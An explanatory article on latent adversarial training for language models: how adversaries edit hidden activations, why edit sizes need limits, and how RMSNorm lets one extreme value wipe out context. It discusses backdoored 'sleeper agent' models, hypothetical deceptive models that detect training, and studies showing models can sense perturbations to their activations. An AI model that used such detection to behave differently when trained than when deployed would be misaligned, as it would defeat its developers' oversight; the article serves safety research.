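# Limits on the size of adversarial activation edits, and how one extreme value can derail a language model

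## Adversaries that edit a model's activations during training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method for making neural networks, particularly language models, behave well in situations their developers did not foresee. While the model processes a training example, a second procedure, called the adversary, edits some of the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes between the input and the output. These activations are called latent because users never see them. The adversary chooses edits that make the output worse, and training adjusts the model until it behaves properly despite them. The method is still in use. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies it to three open models of roughly seven to nine billion parameters to keep them from leaking information.

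Whoever runs such training has to decide how large an edit the adversary may make. Choosing a limit requires knowing something about what the activations are and how the model uses them.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, on which some of the early LAT experiments ran, each vector has 4,096 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, meaning stacks of layers of a particular design, and Llama-2-7B has 32 of them. Each layer adds something to each token's vector. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) writes the step for one token as

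h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of the layer's attention block and m(l) that of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, in these models the earlier ones. The MLP works on one token at a time. Neither block overwrites the old vector. Whatever enters the sum at layer 5 is still part of it at layer 30, unless some layer in between adds something that cancels it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it is where LAT adversaries usually make their edits.

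The sum can grow as layers add to it, so in most designs each block works on a rescaled copy. Many recent open models do the rescaling with RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation. For a vector h with n entries it computes

RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²) / n)

and then replaces each entry hᵢ with gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h), where gᵢ is a scale that the model learned in training. (A tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero.) Take the vector (2, −2, 2, −2). Its root mean square is 2, so with all the scales set to 1 the output is (1, −1, 1, −1). The vector (20, −20, 20, −20) gives the same output. The blocks therefore receive the direction of the vector and almost nothing about its length. All the entries also share a single divisor, so a change to one entry rescales the others.

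After the last layer the model normalises the final token's vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This yields a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Because of the exponential, a token whose logit is 5 higher than another's is about 148 times as likely. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. An edit in a middle layer can therefore affect the output both through the remaining layers at the same token and through later tokens that attend to it.

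### Moving the attack inside the model

Ordinary adversarial training is older than LAT and grew up around image classifiers, which small changes to the pixels can fool. The developer trains the classifier on images that an adversary has altered for the purpose. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the standard objective as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

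min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L( g( f(xᵢ + δᵢ) ), yᵢ ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The input is xᵢ and the desired output is yᵢ. A chosen layer splits the network into f, which runs from the input up to that layer, and g, which runs from there to the output. The loss L measures how far the output is from the desired one. For each example, the adversary looks for the change δᵢ to the layer's activations that maximizes the loss, subject to a size limit ε. Training then adjusts the model's weights θ to make that worst-case loss small. In practice, training alternates between several steps on δᵢ, usually by projected gradient descent, and an update to θ.

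The latent version is

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

and the only difference is the position of one bracket. The adversary now adds δᵢ to f(xᵢ), the hidden state that the first part of the network has produced, and leaves the input alone. For text this has a practical advantage, since nobody can add 0.01 to a word. An adversary that works on tokens has to search through discrete substitutions, which is slow, whereas hidden states are continuous and gradients apply to them directly.

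The bars in ‖δ‖ can stand for different measures of size. Suppose an edit adds 3 to one activation, subtracts 4 from another and leaves the rest unchanged.

- L-infinity is the largest absolute entry, here 4.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute entries, here 7.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, here 5.
- L0 is the number of entries changed, here 2.

Both formulas describe an untargeted adversary, which pushes the model away from the desired output in any direction, whereas a targeted adversary pushes it towards a specific bad output. Casper and colleagues left the targeted variant to future work, and Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their adversary chooses δᵢ to minimise the loss on a bad completion ỹᵢ. To defend against jailbreaks, which are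 prompts that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse, they use training examples that each contain a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The adversary edits the residual stream at the positions of the request to make the harmful answer likely, and the model learns to refuse despite the edits.

Targeted training also works with milder material, such as the personality questionnaire statements used in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026). The adversary pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, while training rewards disagreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), a single objective pushes the model away from the harmless completion and towards the harmful one. The adversary maximises the loss on the harmless completion minus the loss on the harmful one.

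### Why anyone would edit activations

One reason to let an adversary edit a model's activations is that some failures cannot be found by searching over inputs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came up with the standard example, which Evan Hubinger discusses in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). RSA-2048 is a very large number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes, which nobody has published. A model could behave well on every input except one that contains these primes. An adversary that can only choose inputs would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour, even if it had a perfect description of how the model works. Ordinary adversarial training would therefore miss the problem however long it ran, and the model would misbehave if somebody later published the primes and they appeared in its input.

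The example is contrived, but Hubinger points out that any condition would work if checking it is much easier than producing an input that meets it. He also considers a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where the adversary could not even show that a triggering input exists.

Checking the factors takes a single multiplication, though, and the model has to use the result. Some state between the input and the output should therefore differ depending on whether the check succeeded, and later layers should act on it. An adversary with access to activations can set that state directly without factoring the number. LAT is motivated by the hope that this may be easier than finding an input that produces the state.

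This is only a hope, because nothing guarantees that the switch is simple. A model could spread the same computation over many activations in a form that no practical search would detect, and deciding whether two circuits compute the same function in general takes a great deal of compute.

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained a "sleeper agent", a language model with a backdoor that made it behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. This trigger is easy to type, but a developer who doesn't know what it is has no particular reason to try it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor, and give this as a reason for turning to latent attacks.

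Casper and colleagues use LAT to protect models against failures that arrive through the input after deployment and that developers cannot describe beforehand, such as new kinds of jailbreak or trojans (also called backdoors). The activation edits stand in for these failures during training. Nobody in their threat model has access to the latent space, and resistance to latent edits is not their ultimate goal. In their experiments, they first planted trojans in each model by poisoning its training data, then ran LAT on clean data that contained none of the triggers. They also tested the image and text classifiers against classes of attack not used in training. All the test attacks came through the input.

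Casper and colleagues add in a footnote that real inputs cannot, in general, produce every latent state. An adversary that edits latent states directly can therefore set up the internal conditions of a failure even when nobody can write down the input that would trigger it. But it can also put the model into states that no text would cause, and good behaviour in those states is worth little by itself.

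### From pseudo-inputs to the Surgeon

In a list of ways to make an adversary's job easier, first published in 2018, Christiano suggested letting the adversary control some of the model's internal computation. He wrote that the adversary should be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but warned that one with too much power could trivially cause a catastrophic failure.

Hubinger's 2019 version, which he called relaxed adversarial training, used descriptions of inputs instead of edits. The adversary only has to describe an input on which the model would behave unacceptably, without producing one. Hubinger, following Christiano, calls this description a pseudo-input. An example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano set two conditions for the scheme. It must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, and it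 must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input that exposes bad behaviour if there is any. These conditions can conflict. The description "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" meets the second condition but not the first, because no model could be safe against it, so Christiano's framework excludes such descriptions.

Hubinger doubted that a flat prohibition was the natural way to do this. He proposed to weight each pseudo-input by its probability:

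penalty = P(the described situation arises in deployment) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given that it arises)

An adversary then gains very little by describing a wildly improbable situation. Limits on edits to hidden states must meet the same two demands, but these edits have no obvious probability.

Adam Jermyn proposed the latent form as one kind of relaxed adversarial training in a June 2022 post, *Latent Adversarial Training*. He called the model under training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. The Agent processes an input, the Surgeon alters its activations with instructions such as "this neuron gets +5", and training makes the Agent robust to the alteration. Jermyn compared the edits to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can force the idea of hurting someone into the Agent's processing of a harmless input, and the Agent has to learn not to act on it.

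The Surgeon could choose its edits by following the gradient of the Agent's loss, or by trying random changes and keeping those that do damage. Jermyn imagined something like a fuzzer, a program that software testers use to feed other programs odd data until they crash, except that the Surgeon can write to the program's memory. He wanted the Surgeon to be simple because a large neural network in that role might have aims of its own and train the Agent to serve them.

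Jermyn acknowledged that the plan could fail if the Agent's calculations are in effect encrypted, because the Surgeon would then be unable to find a switch between good and bad behaviour. He thought this unlikely in a model that is not actively deceiving anyone. His "weak suspicion" was that deception begins as a simple circuit that detects training and is connected to such a switch. He thought LAT could not fix a model that was already robustly deceptive, so it would have to run from the beginning.

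The opposite failure is a Surgeon that always wins. Jermyn proposed three constraints to prevent this. First, the Surgeon may not edit the last few layers. If the goal is a model that never writes the word "kill", for example, a Surgeon editing the final layer can push the activations towards the tokens that spell it, and no amount of training would help. Second, the Surgeon should change only a small share of the activations in a layer, perhaps 10%, since otherwise it could replace the Agent's whole internal state from that point on. Third, the size of each edit should be limited. Jermyn would allow the Surgeon to add 5 to an activation but not 10⁹, because an extreme enough change to even one activation can probably break the output in unhelpful ways.

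## Why the size of each edit needs a limit

Jermyn argues for allowing +5 but not 10⁹ in only two sentences of *Latent Adversarial Training*, and he hedges both with "probably". Plain-text copies of the post print the larger number as "+109", which would make the limit much stricter. The number is almost certainly 10⁹ with the superscript lost, because a mirror of the post on another site leaves a gap there, as it does for the other typeset formulas.

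Jermyn reports no experiments, but he expects tests on small models to show which constraints the Surgeon needs, because an adversary that wins by doing something extreme probably looks much the same at any scale. He says he could be wrong about this.

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

- An extreme enough edit causes a high loss whatever the model has learned.
- A loss caused in this way is no evidence that the model would misbehave without the edit.
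- Training the model on that loss therefore does not make it safer.

Each of these claims holds under some conditions and fails under others.

### When no model can win

The claim about high loss is easy to prove if the adversary may change every activation in a layer by any amount. Let h be the hidden state that one prompt produces at that layer, and h′ the state that a different prompt of the same length produces. Adding the edit δ = h′ − h turns h into h′, so the later layers produce the same output as they would for the other prompt. If the two prompts call for different replies, the model must get at least one wrong.

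A toy classifier shows how this depends on the limit. Suppose two classes are equally likely, and a fixed encoder gives examples of one class the latent value +1 and examples of the other −1. The adversary adds a number δ to the latent value, with |δ| ≤ ε. The classifier receives only the edited value and outputs a probability for each class. Its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true class.

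With ε = 0.5, the positive examples end up between 0.5 and 1.5 and the negative ones between −1.5 and −0.5. These ranges do not touch, so a classifier that uses the sign can have a worst-case loss arbitrarily close to zero. The same is true for every limit below 1.

At ε = 1 the adversary can move both classes to 0. If the classifier gives the positive class probability p there, its average worst-case loss is at least

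½ · (−ln p) + ½ · (−ln(1 − p))

This is smallest at p = ½, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693. A classifier that ignores the latent value and always answers 50/50 has exactly this loss, and training cannot produce a better classifier.

Raising the limit further leaves the optimal worst-case loss at 0.693 but changes how optimal classifiers can treat unedited examples. For limits between 1 and 2, an optimal classifier may still classify the unedited values correctly, because +1 and −1 lie outside the range that both classes can reach. However, doing so doesn't reduce its worst-case loss. From ε = 2 upwards, an edit can move either class to the other's unedited value, so every optimal classifier assigns each class a probability of 50%, even on unedited examples. Training against this adversary would therefore remove the classifier's ability to tell unedited examples apart.

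*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) works out the general two-class case for edits to inputs. It uses a graph that links two examples from different classes whenever the adversary could turn both into the same input. For a linked pair, the probabilities that a classifier gives to the correct classes can sum to at most 1. Minimising the average loss under these constraints gives a lower bound on the loss of any classifier. If every example of one class is linked to every example of the other, a classifier's best option is to predict each class with a probability equal to its frequency.

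They also calculated the floor for real images, with an L2 limit on the edit. For telling handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset, the floor stayed at zero until the limit reached about 3. For a similar two-class task on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) with a limit of 5, the floor was 0.401, while standard adversarial training reached a loss of 0.451 on the training data. Most of that loss was therefore due to the size of the allowed edits, and a better classifier could not have removed it.

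Their method checks pairs of examples from two classes for overlap, a check that has no obvious counterpart for a language model that writes free text. Jermyn offers a cruder warning sign. If the Agent always does badly after the Surgeon's edits, the Surgeon has too much freedom and training is making no progress. In the toy case, a developer would see the loss stuck at 0.693. A stuck loss can have other causes, such as too little training, but it gives the developer a reason to investigate. Jermyn also suggests starting with tight constraints and loosening them as the Agent improves, though he thinks a Surgeon with enough freedom should always win in the end.

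The toy case is simpler than LAT in two ways. First, its encoder is fixed, whereas LAT can also train the layers before the edit. Those layers could learn to put the two classes at +10 and −10, where an edit of size 1 would not change the classification, though no spacing is wide enough against an adversary with no limit. Second, the toy classifier has a single latent value, which the adversary controls completely. An edit to one activation in Llama-2-7B leaves the other 4,095 entries of that token's vector unchanged, so they may still hold the necessary information. Jermyn's claim about a single activation therefore requires some way for one extreme value to spoil the rest, and RMSNorm's shared divisor is the obvious candidate.

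If every training example calls for a refusal, a model can keep its loss low under nearly any edit by always refusing. However badly the adversary scrambles its middle layers, it only needs enough layers after the edit to produce the refusal. High loss is therefore unavoidable only when the right output depends on information that the edit removes.

### Why the forced loss teaches nothing useful

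A high loss means only that the model's output is far from the desired one. If the desired output is a refusal, random tokens and instructions for making a bomb both give a high loss, but only the instructions would worry a safety researcher. Text would also probably never cause an activation of 10⁹, so a failure at that value matters little.

In their experiments, Casper and colleagues not only applied the limit ε but also clipped the edited activations to the range between the smallest and largest unedited activations in the current batch. They did this to reduce the risk of attacks ending up in "an irrelevant part of the latent space". But size is only a rough guide to relevance, because a rare trigger could also push some activation far outside its usual range. A limit might then stop the adversary from finding it.

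Extreme edits can also keep an adversary from finding more useful ones. The adversary looks for the edit with the highest loss, and an edit that makes the model produce garbage has a very high loss. For example, if an edit makes every token equally likely in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the loss is ln 32,000, or about 10.4, on every token of the desired reply.

An edit that makes the model inclined to answer a harmful request can give an average loss well below 10.4, because training usually computes the loss on each token of the refusal given the refusal's earlier tokens. The first word or two may be very unlikely, but after "I can't help" the rest of the sentence is easy to predict. An untargeted adversary that could make either edit would therefore produce the garbage, and training would never reach the misbehaviour the developer wanted to find. This is inferred from how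 the loss works, not measured, but it suggests that leaving out the limit can do more harm than just wasting compute.

### Learning to recognise the edit

Training on extreme edits could also teach the model to refuse when its activations look abnormal and otherwise behave as before. Developers generally want the model to stay useful, so they may also train it on unedited examples, and this rule would be an easy way to do well on both kinds of example. But during deployment nobody edits the activations, and jailbreaks arrive as ordinary text. The model might then never detect anything abnormal, and it would be as easy to jailbreak as it was before training.

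This is an inference about what LAT could teach, but similar things happen elsewhere. Ordinary adversarial training sometimes fails to generalise, and Casper and colleagues suggest this is partly due to shortcut learning, in which a network learns an incidental feature of its training data instead of the intended concept. An activation of 10⁹ would be a very easy feature to learn. Jermyn's warning sign would not reveal the problem, because the Surgeon would stop winning and training would appear to have worked.

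A size limit makes the edits less noticeable. How much this helps depends on how well models can recognise moderate disturbances in their own activations. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, using eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They applied either dropout or Gaussian noise to the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in every layer, for every token of a chosen sentence. Dropout sets each entry to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each entry. The researchers then asked the model a multiple-choice question and took its most likely next token as the answer.

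In the simplest test, the model saw two sentences and had to pick the one that had been disturbed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With a strong enough disturbance, all eight models were right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. To rule out that the disturbance simply drew the models towards that sentence, the researchers also asked easy questions about content, such as which of two sentences was about animals. Each model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it could pick out the disturbed sentence and still answered at least 95% of the easy questions correctly. A lower probability for the disturbed sentences did not explain most models' results either.

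These ranges differed greatly from model to model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 made no difference to Seed-OSS-36B's choices, while Mistral-Small-24B began to fail the easy questions at strengths just above 0.004. A number such as +5 therefore means little unless we know which model it applies to.

In a harder test, which is closer to what the shortcut would require, the model received a single sentence and had to report whether anything had disturbed it.

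| Condition | How often the models answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | at most 12.6%, for every model |
| Weakest setting in each model's range | at most 16.2%, for every model |
| Strongest dropout in the range | at least 66%, for most models |
| Strongest noise in the range | at least 95.9%, for most models |

Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did worse than the other five. The researchers also asked questions whose answer was plainly no, such as whether an English sentence was in French. No model answered yes to these more than 17.1% of the time, so the high figures do not come from a general tendency to answer yes.

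According to their documentation, none of these models was trained with dropout or noise of this kind. They could still report disturbances too weak to stop them from answering simple questions, so a limit that only keeps edits from breaking the model would leave many edits recognisable. The low figures at the weakest setting suggest that much smaller edits may go unnoticed, but these might also be too small to bring out any bad behaviour.

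Fornasiere and colleagues connect their result to what they call training awareness. Developers use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards, so a model that detected dropout could distinguish training from later use and might behave differently in each. The edits in LAT also occur only during training, so the same concern would apply to them.

None of this shows that LAT teaches the shortcut. An adversary usually edits the residual stream at chosen layers and in a computed direction, while the disturbances in this study were random and affected every layer. Answering a question about a disturbance is also different from refusing because of it.

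In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report directed edits. Each edit added a vector representing a concept, such as "London", to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the edits after training, up from 7.9%, on concepts that were not in its training data. None of the trained models reported an edit on clean prompts in this test. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was close to zero when the researchers multiplied the vector by less than 1, and above 90% when they doubled it.

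The detector that Gemma learned was fairly narrow. It rejected random noise of the same length in 94% of trials, and it missed nearly all concept vectors whose directions differed greatly from those in training. Learning to detect edits also did not help models resist them. The researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often after the detection training than before. Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. But this training rewarded models only for reporting edits, while LAT rewards a model for behaving well under them. LAT could therefore produce the link between detection and refusal that these models lacked.

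### Untargeted and targeted adversaries

Jermyn's Surgeon is untargeted. It looks for any change that raises the Agent's loss, including one that makes the Agent output garbage. The adversary that Sheshadri and colleagues use is targeted and has to make a particular harmful answer likely. An edit that makes all 32,000 tokens equally likely gives a loss of 10.4 per token on that answer too. The adversary minimises this loss, so following the gradient should lead it away from edits that wreck the output. The same is true if the adversary maximises the loss on the harmless reply minus the loss on the harmful one, because that difference is zero per token when all tokens are equally likely.

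Some results in *Steering Awareness* support this. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa multiplied their wrong-answer vectors by 32, 55% of the replies from the original Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent, so they did not give the wrong answer the vector was meant to produce. These vectors were fixed. An adversary that adjusts its edit at every step might do better, but it would still have to keep the output coherent.

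This makes Jermyn's remark about a single activation much weaker. One enormous number is a poor way to specify a paragraph of text, unless the model already has a mechanism that this activation triggers to produce the harmful answer. Such a mechanism is what the adversary was searching for.

The broader case for a limit still holds, because a targeted adversary with enough freedom could dictate the answer. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an answer of 50 tokens takes about 750 bits to specify. An adversary that edits one layer of Llama-2-7B at 20 token positions controls 81,920 numbers. In principle, that is plenty to encode the whole answer in the edit and have the later layers read it out. The model would then produce fluent, harmful text that is no evidence of what it would write without the edit. Jermyn's example of a Surgeon that forces the word "kill" from the final layer is a small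 version of this.

Such a failure may be harder to spot than garbage, because it looks just like the misbehaviour the developer hoped to find. A targeted adversary can probably work with a looser limit than an untargeted one, since its objective already favours coherent output, but it still needs a limit. Having a target doesn't prevent the shortcut either, because a large edit can make the activations look abnormal whatever text the adversary targets.

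## What one extreme value does inside a transformer

In a Llama-style model, RMSNorm divides every value in a token's vector by a shared divisor, so one extreme value increases the divisor and shrinks the others. Most of what follows derives this effect from the model's formulas, using a much simplified vector. The numbers are calculated rather than measured, and real models depart from them in several ways.

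### One large entry and a shared divisor

Take the residual-stream vector of one token, with 4,096 entries that all have magnitude 1, some positive and some negative. An edit then gives one entry the value M. Leaving out the learned scales, RMSNorm divides every entry by

RMS = √((4095 + M²) / 4096)

| M | RMS | Other entries after normalisation | Edited entry after normalisation | Its share of the squared length |
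|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.003 | 0.997 | 4.99 | 0.6% |
| 64 | 1.414 | 0.707 | 45.3 | 50% |
| 640 | 10.05 | 0.0995 | 63.7 | 99% |
| 10⁹ | 15,625,000 | 0.000000064 | 64.0 | almost 100% |

At M = 5 the next block receives nearly the same vector as before. At M = 64, the square root of 4,096, the square of the edited entry (the spike) matches the sum of the squares of all the others. Above that, the spike's normalised value hardly grows as M increases. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) proves that no entry of a normalised vector with n entries can exceed √n in magnitude, because a vector is at least as long as its largest entry.

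Raising M further therefore only makes the other entries smaller, and most of the damage occurs at lower values of M. At M = 10,000 the other entries are already down to 0.0064, so for this vector a limit of 10,000 would be hardly better than no limit.

These thresholds scale with the size of the ordinary entries. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a median magnitude of about 0.2 in a hidden state of Llama-2-7B. If all the ordinary entries had that size, a spike of 12.8 would make up half the squared length, and a spike of 5 would shrink the other entries by about 7%.

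The divisor depends on the sum of the squares, so many moderate edits can have as much effect as one large one. Jermyn's examples were an edit of +5 and a Surgeon that may change 10% of a layer. If 410 of the 4,096 entries in the toy vector have the value 5, they account for 74% of the squared length and the rest shrink to 0.54, which is more than a single entry of 64 would shrink them.

### From the edited layer to the output

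Suppose the edit sets M to 10⁹ after layer 5 of 32. Every later block normalises the vector and multiplies it by weight matrices. In a matrix row whose weights all have roughly the same magnitude w, the spike contributes 64w to the result. The other 4,095 entries contribute about 0.000000064w each, with mixed signs, so their sum is typically around 0.000004w. These entries hold what the model has computed about the text so far, and the spike outweighs them by about 16 million to one. The information is still in the residual stream at its old size, but it is almost absent from the normalised copies that the blocks use.

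A later block could bring it back by cancelling the spike, but each block can add only a limited amount. That limit depends only on the block's weights, because the normalised vector always has length 64, whatever M is. Attention outputs are weighted averages of vectors computed from normalised inputs. The MLP in Llama models multiplies two projections of its input, so its output grows roughly with the square of the input, but the input's length is fixed. If each of the 54 blocks after layer 5 subtracted 3,000 from the spike, they would remove 162,000 in total, or 0.016% of it.

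The last normalisation again gives 64 in one place and almost nothing elsewhere. With k for the edited entry, the logit of token v is then

z(v) ≈ 64 · g(k) · W(v, k)

where g(k) is the learned scale for entry k and W(v, k) is the number in row v and column k of the output matrix. The prompt does not appear in this formula. A question about the weather and a request for a bomb recipe would lead to the same probabilities for the next token. An edit of −10⁹ would reverse the sign of every logit, so that the most likely token became the least likely.

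The numbers in that column determine whether the output is a near-random token or always the same one. If, for illustration, g(k) · W(v, k) follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02 across a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even the most likely token would have a probability well below 1%. The loss on a desired token unrelated to column k would average about 11.2, somewhat worse than the 10.4 of a uniform guess. If the numbers in the column were much larger, the model would give almost all the probability to one arbitrary token, and the loss on any other would be higher still.

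The same division weakens the training signal. The loss depends on the unedited entries at this position only through their normalised copies, so the gradient reaching them shrinks by a factor of about 16 million, roughly in proportion to the RMS. The layers before the edit therefore learn almost nothing from that position. The layers after it still receive gradients, but they learn from an input that is the same for every prompt.

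### Where trained models depart from the calculation

Real models do cancel some spikes. Many produce a few very large values of their own, known as massive activations, and still work normally. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these values through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them to a few entries of the residual stream, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the fourth of the 64 blocks creates the spikes and the 62nd removes them. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same entries.

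So a spike in the residual stream can be cancelled before it reaches the output, unlike the spike in the derivation. But the cancelling blocks learned to remove values of a certain size from certain entries. An edit to a different entry would probably not trigger them, and they would remove almost none of an edit of 10⁹.

The same study supports the part of the derivation about lost context. Before the early block in Llama-2-7B creates the spikes, the vectors of the affected tokens point in varied directions. Afterwards they point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Sun, Chen and colleagues similarly found that the vectors of a word and a line break became almost identical after normalisation in both Llama-2-7B and Microsoft's Phi-2.

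Natural spikes also make their own positions less sensitive to edits. The largest spike that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B is 2,622, which alone makes the RMS at that position at least 41. Adding 5 to another entry there changes its normalised value by at most 0.12. At a position where all the entries have magnitude 0.2, an entry of 5 has a normalised value of about 23, so the same edit has nearly 200 times the effect.

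The calculation left out the learned scales, which can only help to a limited extent. A scale near zero for entry k would nearly remove the spike from a block's input, but RMSNorm would already have shrunk the other entries, and they would stay small. Larger scales for those entries would compensate, but the model would also apply them to every unedited token.

### How far the damage spreads to other tokens

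Attention is the only way for information to move from one token's vector to another's. For each token, an attention head multiplies the normalised vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, uses softmax to turn the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values.

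The head normalises its input before doing anything else, so the number 10⁹ itself never reaches another position. At the spiked position, the key and the value are then each about 64 times one row of a weight matrix. They are therefore the same for every prompt, except that Llama rotates keys to mark their position. From this position, another token can receive only that fixed value, multiplied by a weight of at most 1.

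The harm the fixed value does depends on the attention weight it gets. Suppose a token attends to the spiked position and to 100 ordinary positions that all have a score of 0. If the spiked position also scores 0, it gets about 1% of the weight. At a score of 5 it gets 60%, and at 10 it gets 99.5%, which leaves almost nothing for the rest of the text. At −10 it gets almost no weight, and later tokens lose only the information from that one position. Some of that information may already have reached them through the layers before the edit.

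High attention scores are common for natural spikes. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that from layer 3 onwards, most of the attention in Llama-2-7B goes to the tokens with massive activations, and that the other tokens receive nearly identical values from them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain this geometrically. The keys of spiked tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions, and in some heads, but not others, they lie closer to the queries of ordinary tokens than the ordinary keys do. These models learned to use their own spikes, but an edit to an arbitrary entry has no trained role, so which heads attend mostly to the edited token would be largely a matter of chance.

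The effect therefore depends on which token the adversary edits. If it is the last token of the prompt, the first word of the reply comes from the prompt-independent logits above. The next token's vector is unedited, so the model may recover from the odd beginning. If the adversary edits a single token earlier in the prompt, the edit affects the reply only through attention, and the reply may hardly change.

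An adversary that puts the same spike at every position of the prompt does more damage. All the values from the prompt are then identical, so an attention head's weighted average of them is that same vector, whatever the weights. From the edited layer onwards, the reply positions receive no more information about the prompt, though they keep what they gathered from the clean prompt vectors in earlier layers. The adversary that Sheshadri and colleagues use also edits only the request, so the model still has working vectors at the reply positions and can write a fluent refusal even if it has no information about what it is refusing.

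If the edit also covers the reply, the model can't reliably produce even a fixed refusal. It gives the same next-token probabilities at every position, so it can't favor "I" at the start of "I can't help with that" and "with" three words later. For a refusal of ten different tokens, the lowest possible loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, per token, which it reaches by giving each token a probability of 10%. If it always picks the most likely token, it will repeat that token until generation stops.

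### Edits elsewhere in the network

Jermyn's instruction "this neuron gets +5" could also refer to a neuron inside an MLP block. A Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters has 11,008 such neurons in each layer. The block multiplies each neuron's value by a fixed vector, the neuron's output direction, and adds the result to the residual stream. A large edit to one neuron therefore changes many entries of the residual stream.

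Suppose the output direction has length 1 and spreads evenly over all 4,096 entries, so that each is 1/64. An edit of +640 to the neuron then adds 10 to every entry of the toy vector. After normalisation the entries lie between about 0.9 and 1.1. None of them looks unusual, but the differences between them, which carry the context, have shrunk to a tenth of their size, as with a single entry of 640. If the edit is large enough, the final probabilities again do not depend on the prompt. They depend on the neuron's output direction rather than on a single column of the output matrix. A check for large individual entries after normalisation would miss this edit.

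Edits inside an attention head can be worse, because they come after the normalisation that would have limited them. If the adversary adds 10⁹ to one entry of a value vector, a later token that attends to this position with a weight of only 1% still receives 10⁷ in that entry. The head's output matrix spreads this over the later token's residual stream, where it far outweighs the information from the context as well. One edit can then ruin every later position that attends even slightly to the edited one. Adding the same amount to one entry of a key tends to make attention to that position all or nothing. The position gets practically all of a query's attention if the query's matching entry is positive, and none if it is negative.

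### Other ways of normalising

Phi-2 and some other models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) introduced RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction. With LayerNorm, a spike of 10⁹ also shifts the mean, so the other entries end up near −1/64, or −0.016, instead of near zero. They still differ from one another by only around 0.0000001. The final logits depend on every column of the output matrix and on LayerNorm's learned offsets, but they remain the same for every prompt.

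Where a model normalises matters more than which of the two formulas it uses. Llama models are "pre-norm", which means that they normalise the input of each block and leave the residual stream alone. The original transformer was "post-norm". Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, write the two designs as

pre-norm: y = x + Module(Norm(x))

post-norm: y = Norm(x + Module(x))

where Module is an attention or MLP block. In a post-norm model, a spike added between two blocks goes into the next block at full size. If that is an attention block, the huge key and value affect later tokens in the way just described, and a token that attends to the spike receives a vector that drowns its own. The model then normalises the residual stream itself, so the context at these positions shrinks for good and not only in temporary copies. On the other hand, the spike is now no larger than about 64, and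 later blocks can add new information of a comparable size, for example from earlier tokens that the edit did not touch. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), modern transformers have replaced post-norm with other designs, so this case is mostly of historical interest.

One newer design also normalises what each block adds to the residual stream. Kim and colleagues call it peri-norm and name Google's Gemma 2 and the open model OLMo 2 as examples of models that normalise block outputs. In their own models of up to 3.2 billion parameters, residual-stream values grew much less from layer to layer than with pre-norm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that the extra normalisation reduced the largest natural activation from 3,818 to 520.

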